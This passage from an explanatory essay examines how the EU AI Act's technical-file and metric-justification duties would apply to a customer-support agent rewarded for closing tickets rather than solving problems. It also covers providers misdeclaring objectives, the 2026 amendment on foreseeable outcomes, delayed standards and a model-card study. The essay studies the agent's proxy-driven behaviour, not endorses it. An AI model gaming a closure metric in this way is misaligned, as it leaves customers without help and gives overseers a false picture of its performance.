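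If the company also has the agent score its staff, the system becomes high-risk. From December 2027, a new system of this kind would need entries like these (the wording is illustrative):

| Duty | What the company might write | Does the target appear? |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended purpose | "Answers router customers and scores the staff who take over their cases" | No |
| State what the system is designed to optimise | "Tickets closed per hour" | Yes, if the company counts choosing between versions as part of the design |
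| Justify the performance metrics | "Closed tickets usually mean answered customers" | Yes, if closures are among the metrics |
| Test against metrics set in advance | "Scores agree with a manager's in nine cases out of ten" | Only if a test uses it |
| Give instructions to deployers | Purpose, accuracy and limits | Not necessarily |

The justification of the metrics is probably the most useful entry, because the company would have to explain in writing how closing a ticket shows that the customer got an answer. But an authority may have little power to object to the explanation. Risk management under the Act concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, and four days without an internet connection would not usually harm any of these. The company could also build the staff scoring as a separate system, which would probably take the replies out of the high-risk class again.

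When a company buys a finished agent, the vendor's documentation may not include the target the buyer optimises for. For example, the vendor might truthfully document that it trained the agent on confirmed fixes, but the buyer might then choose the settings that produce the most closures.

### Declared purposes and actual behaviour

A provider could also write "customer satisfaction" in the file but train the system on closures. It could be fined under the Act for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. Authorities can also demand a high-risk system's source code once documents and tests have proved insufficient. The code might show that the training program rewards closures, but not that a manager routinely chooses versions by the same figure.

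One of the 2026 amendments relies less on what the provider declares. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't defend itself merely by declaring an innocent purpose. Applied to a support desk, the same test would depend on whether rewarding closures foreseeably leads to unsolved problems, whatever the company says the agent is for. Nobody appears to have proposed extending the test to customer service, and the burden would be hard to justify when the usual harm is a few hours of wasted time.

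There is very little evidence on whether any of these duties changes how companies optimise their systems. For high-risk systems, no compliance data can exist yet. The standards setting out how providers can comply are also late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The law firm Gowling WLG's commentary *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* calls intended purpose an "often underdeveloped" concept and warns that many organisations underestimate how much of their AI is high-risk. These are the impressions of lawyers who advise on the subject and are not based on a count.

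Model cards have a longer record than the AI Act's technical files. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. These cards were voluntary, so a legal duty might produce fuller ones. The study also used completed sections as a proxy for good documentation, but a complete card can still misdescribe the model. To test the AI Act's version, an authority could sample technical files after December 2027 and compare each stated objective with the reward in the training code and the figures managers used to choose between versions. It could then publish how often they agreed.
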